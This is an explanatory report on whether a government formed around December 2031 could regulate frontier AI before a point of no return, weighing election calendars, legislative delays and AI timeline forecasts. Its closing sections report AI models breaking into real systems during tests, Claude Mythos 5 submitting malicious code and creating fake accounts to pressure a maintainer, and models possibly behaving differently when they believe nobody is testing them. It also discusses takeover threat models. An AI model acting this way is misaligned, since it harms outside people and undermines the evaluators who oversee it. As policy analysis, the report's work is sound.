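# Could a government formed in five years act in time on AI and other catastrophic risks?

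## The question, the election calendar and the steps from taking office to an enforceable rule

Catastrophic risks are risks of harm on the scale of a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or human extinction. Governments have dealt with pandemics and nuclear weapons for decades, but artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer risk. The worry is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about superintelligence, which may follow it and would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Someone could use such a system to build a weapon, or people could lose control of it.

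The question is whether a government that takes office around December 2031, five years after December 2026, could still act in time on AI and other catastrophic risks. A government can respond to such risks with a binding rule, which is a legal duty that a public body can enforce, such as a duty to test an AI model before release. To make one, someone has to win or inherit office, pass a law and then find people to enforce it. The dates at which governments can take these steps make up the political timeline. The expected dates at which AI reaches given abilities make up the technological timeline, and nothing ensures that the two match.

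### The point of no return

To act in time, a government would have to act before the point of no return, the day on which people who want to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This is a better deadline than the catastrophe itself, which would be too late. It comes from *The date of AI Takeover*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project. The point of no return may come years before any AI holds political power.

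Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could become too late to act. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI that is still confined to its computers, nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals are about to finish their own versions. There is no time to persuade the rivals, so the outcome is settled even if the takeover itself takes years. In the second, many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and society is so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. Only the first example requires anything close to superintelligence. The other two are political failures, and even a government with a comfortable majority could come to power too late to reverse them.

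A reader objected in the comments that no such date exists in the world itself, and gave the example of a falling ball and a net of limited strength. A ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so a net that can stop a ball moving at up to 19.6 metres per second can catch it during the first two seconds, and a net that can handle twice that speed can catch it during the first four. The last moment to catch the ball therefore depends on the net. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the post had tied the date to a particular "we" with some amount of influence to lose.

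The objection is right, and it matters more for governments than for the people Kokotajlo had in mind, who were choosing careers. A government that can order a data centre to shut down has more power to intervene than one that can only publish guidance. The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, presumably has a later point of no return than a country with no frontier developers. For some small countries acting alone, that date may always have been in the past. The same critic doubted that influence would run out on any identifiable day, and Kokotajlo's post does allow for a gradual loss over several years, perhaps one already under way. A single date is therefore a simplification, but it is useful because it allows a simple test.

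Call the date on which a government takes office T, its response lag L, and the point of no return P. The government is in time if

T + L < P

The response lag is the time from taking office, or from a clear warning, to a rule or measure that has effect. A signed law with a start date two years away has no effect until that date. If T is 1 December 2031 and L is eighteen months, the rule takes effect on 1 June 2033, and the government is in time only if P is later than that. Even a rule that takes effect in time can be a bad one. Because L and P are both uncertain (forecasts of dangerous AI differ by decades), the answer can only be a probability.

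Pandemics and nuclear war fit this less well, because nobody expects them at a particular stage of technical progress. Each has an annual hazard, the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before, and a slow government leaves people exposed to that hazard for longer. At an illustrative hazard of 1 per cent a year, a two-year delay leaves a chance of just under 2 per cent that the disaster happens before the measure takes effect.

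### The calendar from December 2026

Britain has a deadline for its next general election but no fixed date. The last one took place on 4 July 2024 and the next must be held by 15 August 2029, according to *Calling a general election*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank. The prime minister can ask the King for an earlier election at any time. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has ruled out doing so, according to China Daily's *UK's new PM rules out early general election* (2026). Any parliament elected after December 2026 could sit for five years, past December 2031, so a general election in that month could only be an early one.

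The US Constitution fixes the end of presidential terms at noon on 20 January and of congressional terms at noon on 3 January, as set out in the Government Publishing Office's *Twentieth Amendment* (2022). Presidents serve four years, so the next inaugurations fall in January 2029 and January 2033. Congressional elections are more frequent. Democrats will hold both houses from January 2027, with at least 54 Senate seats and around 256 House seats by the estimate in CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026), while Donald Trump remains president until January 2029.

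The European Union's next elections are in 2029, according to the European Parliament's election website. The last elections ended on 9 June 2024, and Parliament elected the new Commission, the EU's executive, 171 days later, on 27 November 2024, according to a resolution of the European Parliament (2025).

| Date | Event | Distance from December 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 | New US Congress, same president | almost 5 years before |
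| January 2029 | US presidential inauguration, new Congress | 34 months before |
| 2029 | European elections, then a new Commission | 2 to 3 years before |
| By 15 August 2029 | UK general election | at least 27 months before |
| January 2031 | New US Congress, same presidential term | 11 months before |
| January 2033 | US presidential inauguration, new Congress | more than 13 months after |

So "five years" falls between scheduled changes of power in all three places. In the United States, the practical choice is between a government that starts in January 2029, and has been in office for almost three years by December 2031, and one that starts in January 2033, more than a year after that date. A political movement that forms around AI risk and narrowly misses the 2028 election has to wait four years for its next chance at the presidency. If a clear warning arrived at a random moment in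 a presidential term, the wait for the next inauguration would average two years, and the steps below would begin only after that.

Britain shows how a government can change between elections. Keir Starmer announced his resignation as Labour leader on 22 June 2026, and Burnham replaced him four weeks later, on 20 July. Only voters in one constituency took part. ABC News' *Why Britain is getting a new prime minister without a general election* (2026) explains that the leader of the majority party becomes prime minister, and that Labour's rules let an MP challenge for the leadership with the backing of a fifth of the party's MPs. Burnham had the backing of 349 of the 401. Four of the six prime ministers before him in the past decade had also come in through a party contest. A British government that begins in December 2031 would most likely begin this way, with a parliament, a civil service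 and half-finished bills already in place.

### From taking office to a rule that binds

Appointments come first. A British handover is over within hours, but an incoming US president has more than 1,300 posts to fill that need the Senate's consent, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Senate Confirmations Slow to a Crawl* (2024). Since 1981 the Senate has taken an average of 25 days to confirm Cabinet secretaries and 112 days to confirm everyone else. The process has slowed from an average of 69 days under Ronald Reagan to about 192 under Joe Biden.

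In the first 400 days of Trump's second term, Senate confirmation took an average of 157 days, which the Partnership for Public Service's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations* calls the longest delay on record. Biden's average of 192 days is higher, but it covers nearly a whole term, and confirmations tend to be quickest in a president's first year. All these averages start when the White House sends a name to the Senate, so they leave out the search for a candidate. By day 300, the Senate had confirmed 216 people to the roughly 700 posts across the 15 main departments, according to Brookings' *300 days into the Trump administration*. The jobs with neither a confirmed holder nor a nominee in February 2026 included head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the country's main public health agency, which the director of the National Institutes of Health was also running. An acting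 official can keep an agency running, but often lacks the authority to change its course.

A new government can start work before it takes office. The Senate held hearings for twelve of Trump's first-term Cabinet nominees before inauguration, compared with four of Biden's first fifteen.

The next step is to prepare a bill, which in Britain takes a long time and happens mostly out of public view. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) describes the process. A department has usually published a discussion paper and a white paper and run at least one public consultation before it bids for a slot in the year's legislative programme. The Cabinet committee in charge usually receives about twice as many bids as it has slots. Once a bill has a slot, ministers have to agree the policy collectively before government lawyers can start drafting. The department also has to prepare an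 impact assessment and a human rights analysis, and consult the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments where the bill affects their powers. A session of Parliament normally lasts about twelve months, so a bill that fails to get a slot may wait about a year for the next bidding round, unless ministers drop another bill to make room for it.

Custom sets a minimum time for a bill to pass through Parliament. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* lists the usual gaps between stages: two weeks before the first main debate in the Commons, a week or so before committee, another week before the next stage, and then longer gaps in the House of Lords, including two of 14 days. These gaps total ten or eleven weeks, not counting the time committees spend on the text. Westminster Brief's *How Parliament makes laws* (2026) puts the whole passage at several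 months to over a year in practice. Some bills take longer. The Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, found that a year into the 2022–23 session only 22 of 51 government bills had become law.

A refusal by the Lords or an election can delay a bill further. If the Lords refuse a bill, the Commons can override them, but only by passing it again in the next session, with a year between the first main Commons debate and the final Commons vote. The Cabinet Office calls this procedure a last resort. An election is the more common risk, because unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves. In 2024, eight bills passed in the last two sitting days and ten lapsed. One of the ten was a tobacco bill that both main parties supported, and the next government had to reintroduce it.

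Parliament can also legislate very quickly. It passed the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020 in one day. After the Omagh bombing in 1998, it passed a terrorism law within two days of returning from recess, and a Northern Ireland act in 2023 took 19 days. To legislate this quickly, the government needs a majority in the Commons and the consent of the Lords, where it has no built-in majority. The speed weakens scrutiny and makes legal mistakes more likely. It is also easier to legislate quickly when ministers know what the law should say, and they would find that harder to work out for a technology they had only recently begun to worry about than for a trade agreement already negotiated.

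A law may not take effect as soon as it passes. A British Act takes effect on the day of royal assent unless its text provides otherwise, but EachOther, a human rights charity, notes that many Acts start two months later or on a date a minister picks. Much of the detail is also in secondary legislation, the regulations ministers make under an Act, which must be drafted and often need their own vote. For rules that affect business, the Cabinet Office guide directs departments to two start dates a year, 6 April and 1 October, and to a commitment to publish guidance 12 weeks before regulations take effect. If a department publishes its guidance only when the Act passes, an Act passed after 9 July misses the October date and waits until April. In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, publish the final version and then wait at least 30 more days before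 the rule takes effect.

A regulator then has to enforce the law. If an existing regulator gets the job, the wait may be short. A new one would probably take longer, because British departments cannot normally spend money on a new function until the Act has passed, so serious hiring cannot start before then. It might take six to twelve months after royal assent before the new body could inspect an AI developer. This is only a guess, since hiring could be difficult when few people understand frontier models and AI companies pay them well.

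The delay from court challenges is even harder to estimate. In England and Wales, a challenger normally has up to three months to ask for judicial review. Judges there can strike down regulations but not an Act of Parliament, whereas US courts can block both regulations and statutes. A challenge may cause no delay if the judge leaves the rule in force while the case proceeds, or it may add years.

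Adding the British figures gives a rough total. The preparation and regulator rows are estimates, as is the conversion of "several months to over a year" into numbers.

| Step | Emergency | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministers in post | hours | days |
| Policy, consultation, drafting | days | 6 to 12 months |
| Passage | 1 to 19 days | 4 to 14 months |
| Guidance and start date | same day | 3 to 6 months |
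| Extra wait for a new regulator | none, if an existing body does the work | 0 to 6 months |
| Total, without court challenges | days to weeks | 13 to 38 months |

For a government that takes office at the start of December 2031, the ordinary route would produce an enforceable rule between January 2033 and early 2035. The times in the table differ most between columns, and which column applies depends mostly on whether ministers believe they face an emergency and already know what they want. A prepared government could therefore take considerably less time than the ordinary total.

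Burnham was the sixth prime minister to enter Downing Street in ten years, according to New Vision's *Burnham becomes new UK PM after meeting king* (2026), or one every twenty months on average. A prime minister who stayed that long could start work on a rule on the ordinary timetable and leave before it took effect.

### What a government can do on its first day

None of these delays applies to instructions a government gives itself. In early January 2026 the Pentagon issued a directive requiring the US military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Congress passed no new law for it. Lorna Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, an essay from Oxford University's school of government, treats the directive as a sign of anxiety about whether democracies can keep up, and notes that the models still operate under existing law. This directive speeds up AI adoption, but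 a government could use the same kind of order to slow its own adoption or attach safety conditions to what it buys.

Without passing a new law, a new government can fund safety research from existing budgets, open talks with other countries, ask companies for voluntary tests and tell its intelligence agencies to watch for particular dangers. It can also use any power that an earlier law gave to ministers. In Britain, these powers can include making regulations and, under Henry VIII clauses, using regulations to amend Acts of Parliament.

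A government generally cannot create a new duty for a private company by announcement. A licence requirement for training large models, fines for failing a safety test and a right for inspectors to enter a data centre all need a legal basis. If no existing Act supplies one, Parliament or Congress has to. The response lag of a 2031 government therefore depends heavily on laws passed before it takes office. The lag could be weeks if a suitable Act is already in place. Otherwise, the ordinary column applies unless the legislature accepts an emergency timetable.

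### Why the law trails, and why an early law is hard to write

Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He saw two causes. Legal frameworks tend to be written as if technology will not change, so they suit the technology of their time. Legislatures, regulators and courts have also become slower to adjust.

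AI is an extreme case, if the usual estimates are right. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year, while algorithms have become about three times more efficient a year. The think tank multiplies these to get an effective gain of 12 to 15 times a year. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, and over three years that rate compounds to a factor of roughly 1,700 to 3,400. This factor measures what goes into AI systems, and their abilities do not rise in proportion, so it does not mean that AI becomes thousands of times more dangerous while lawmakers deliberate. But a rule that names a fixed amount of computing power, or lists the abilities that seemed alarming when drafting began, could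 be badly out of date by the day it takes effect.

Speed alone does not solve this because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, change is easy but nobody can foresee which changes will be needed. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is embedded in the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s on the motor car, which considered the most serious problem to be the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

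Both halves of the dilemma bear on the condition T + L < P. The first gives reason to doubt that an early law would have been the right one. The Centre for Future Generations makes that complaint about the EU, whose efforts it thinks may be premature and may lock institutions into a path that does not match how AI develops. The second is almost exactly Kokotajlo's example of AI systems that earn too much money for anyone to restrain them, and it gives reason to think P could arrive well before AI can do anything catastrophic.

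Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out wrong. In legislation, that could mean a short Act with an expiry date that lets ministers or an expert body set and revise technical requirements. A House of Lords committee has asked for more expiry dates in fast-tracked laws so that Parliament can reconsider them under less pressure. A short Act of this kind, passed in the late 2020s, would spare a government formed in 2031 most of the delay in the ordinary column. It would also give that government broad powers over an industry before anyone knew who would be in office. A standing Lords committee already scrutinises such delegations of power.

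## Forecasts of when AI could become catastrophic

The point of no return, P, is the hardest quantity to estimate in the test T + L < P, and hardly anyone forecasts it directly. Forecasters instead predict when AI will reach a given ability, such as doing AI research without human help, or how likely AI systems are to take power from people. P can be no later than the date of a takeover, but it could fall before or after AI reaches a given ability, so forecasts of abilities are a looser guide to it. In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their predictions much earlier. Some now expect the decisive developments in 2027, four years before the new government would take office in December 2031.

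### The November 2026 forecasts

The change followed a study of one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

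METR concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to take the 80 per cent estimate largely on trust.

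Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on METR's figures AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. In the group's response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By their definition, this will have arrived roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

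The group used several methods, which gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
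| Simulate AI progress and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The simulation gives a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. The dates are close together, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures. If METR has misjudged the cause of the acceleration, several of these methods are wrong. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

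Paul Christiano made a starker forecast the same week. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture in Toronto on 9 November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

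In an interview with Patel a week later (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives the takeover risk as about 50 per cent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. That equals a constant risk of about 21 per cent a year, which is consistent with his "significantly more" than 10 per cent for the first year.

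These forecasts are judgements and do not come from a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was influenced by METR's finding and by hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, so he has not always predicted disaster. But his forecast and the AI Futures Project's are not independent, since both draw on the same METR report.

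### Surveys and the chance before December 2031

Older surveys of larger groups gave later dates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Linear interpolation between those dates gives about a 20 per cent chance before December 2031. The 50 per cent date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

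Specialists in existential risk expected faster progress. In a survey of several dozen, the median respondent gave AI a 25 per cent chance of being able to fully automate more than 90 per cent of the job roles in the 2025 economy by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. That implies a chance of roughly 35 per cent before December 2031. People who work on a risk may be more likely than others to think it is close. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus, a more mixed group, gave general AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2031 when Benjamin Todd reviewed their forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025).

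The AI Futures Project and Christiano gave probabilities by 2027 or 2029 rather than by 2031. Their probabilities by 2031 must be at least as high, so the table shows their figures as minimums.

| Forecast | Event | Chance before December 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | at least 35 to 65% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | at least a third |
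| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | at least about 50% |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | General AI | about 50% |
| Existential-risk specialists | AI could automate over 90% of job roles | about 35% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | about 20% |

The rows describe different events, so averaging them would make little sense. They also differ in their assumptions. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a pause or a war over Taiwan's chip factories would lower its numbers.

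### Time horizons and how to extrapolate them

Many AI forecasts start from METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. Kwa and colleagues defined it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model nearly always succeeds at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fails more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to these results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours has an even chance at a task that takes a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may need much less time. Its horizon at 80 per cent success is shorter.

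METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If H₀ is today's horizon and D the doubling time, the horizon after t days is

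H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times as long, so the horizon has to double 7.4 times to reach a year (log₂ 167 ≈ 7.4).

| Doubling time | Trend since | One-year horizon reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | 2019 | January 2030 |
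| 131 days | 2023 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | 2024 | November 2027 |

Even on the slowest trend, the horizon reaches one working year almost two years before December 2031, and about eleven working years by that month. The starting figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but this has a fairly small effect on the dates. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches a working year in March 2029 from the low end of the interval and in November 2027 from the high end.

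The calculation depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised others, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

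Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Models passed through this easier range a few years ago, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 may not be a good guide to the next few years.

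It is also unclear what horizon would be dangerous. A model that finishes half of all year-long programming tasks might still be poor at choosing which tasks matter. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In August they used it to forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

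Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the coder arrives in May 2028. The main weakness is the estimate of current uplift. Anthropic staff put it at 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought selection effects had biased these numbers downward. Starting from 1.04 gives a date around April 2030. The range is wide, but all of it falls before December 2031.

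*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also gives a forecast by Brendan Halstead, who thought the group's model was too confident. He put the chance of an automated coder at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. Interpolating between these gives about 68 per cent by December 2031. He made this forecast before METR's report on Anthropic, and he and the others have since moved to earlier dates.

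### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts have underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they expected something in six months, a good rule was to expect it in six to eighteen months.

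Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a careful estimate can go out of date. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon of any AI model would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 35 hours by December.

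The best-known detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI automating coding and then becoming superintelligent over the course of 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule. The scenario was less accurate about mid-2026. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects and make computing power a priority, but by August there was no sign of this. It also predicted better security at the leading company than Anthropic or OpenAI had achieved, a more serious error for anyone worried about theft.

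In November the same forecasters calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grading covered a broader set of measures, so the two results are consistent, but they show that the comparison with the scenario depends on which measures are used.

Forecasters have moved their dates considerably in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Eli Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything went from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. By November, he and his co-authors gave it at least a 35 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Forecasts that change this quickly could change back, especially if outsiders find a mistake in METR's analysis.

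For a government formed in December 2031, though, how wrong the forecasts are matters more than whether they are wrong. At 65 per cent of its original pace, *AI 2027*'s scenario would reach automated coding in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. AI that the AI Futures Project expects by the end of 2027 would arrive as late as December 2031 only if progress from November 2026 ran at less than a quarter of the forecast pace. That would be a much larger error than any of those above, but the evidence for longer timelines gives some reason to think it possible.

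### Evidence for longer timelines

AI is still much worse at open-ended research than at tasks with a checkable answer. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent. The test covered only one research problem, and a model that fails to find a particular breakthrough may still speed up the people who do. Still, the results suggest that public models in October 2026 were some way from replacing researchers.

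METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models probably did poorly because developers train them by rewarding answers a computer can check, which works for code and mathematics but is much harder for choosing a research direction. The index behind the 1.9-fold acceleration consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable results, so it may overstate progress towards a superhuman researcher.

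Figures from inside AI companies are lower too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times as long as either company's.

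A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's trend since 2023, they would reach any given length less than two years later than the extrapolation predicts. At the slower 196-day rate, the delay would be about two years and eight months. A one-year horizon would still arrive before December 2031 on the faster trend and in the second half of 2032 on the slower one. Naam's more important finding is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the dates could move into the late 2030s, but four months of data from one company is a short record on which to base that conclusion.

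Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects, because people have to reorganise their work before a new ability makes much difference. They therefore consider the date an ability arrives the wrong one to watch, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

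This is a good reason to expect slow effects on hospitals, courts and most employers. Slow adoption would also delay the kind of point of no return in Kokotajlo's example, where AI systems earn too much money for anyone to restrain them. The argument is weaker for the risks in Christiano's forecast, because an AI company can adopt its own models at once and the process he fears could take place largely inside a few data centres. An attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt either. Kapoor and his co-authors call resilience in society the most neglected defence, and it would help against attacks whether superintelligence is close or far away.

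### Dangers that already exist

AI can already break into computer networks without help. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network, and both compromised it in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 1 December 2026). The network was hardened and nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.

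In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time, and about eight months later two models had beaten its hardest one. Even the fastest ordinary route to a British law takes longer, at about thirteen months.

Models have also attacked real systems by accident. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google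 confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

An incident at the AI Security Institute is more worrying, because it is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In a July test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. When it later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say that they were being tested, so they may behave differently when they believe nobody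 is testing them.

None of these incidents was catastrophic, and a model that can break into a company is far from one that can take over a country. But a cyberattack on hospitals or power stations would need neither superintelligence nor an AI with its own goals. Theft of AI companies' algorithms could increase the danger, because once the algorithms have spread, a government can no longer control them by regulating the company that developed them. According to Constantin, Christiano said that intruders with very little skill had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms.

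## United Kingdom: a promised AI law, 2023 to 2026

Britain shows how long the response lag can be even when a government takes office promising to act. Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing frontier AI. The new government had a large majority, an expert institute already testing models, and a technology secretary who expected human-level AI before the next election. By December 2026, 29 months after the election, it had not passed a law setting those rules.

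### An institute built in months

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the institute in 2023. In April, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, they turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Setting up the institute took only a little over six months because ministers needed just money, staff and companies willing to cooperate, none of which required a new Act.

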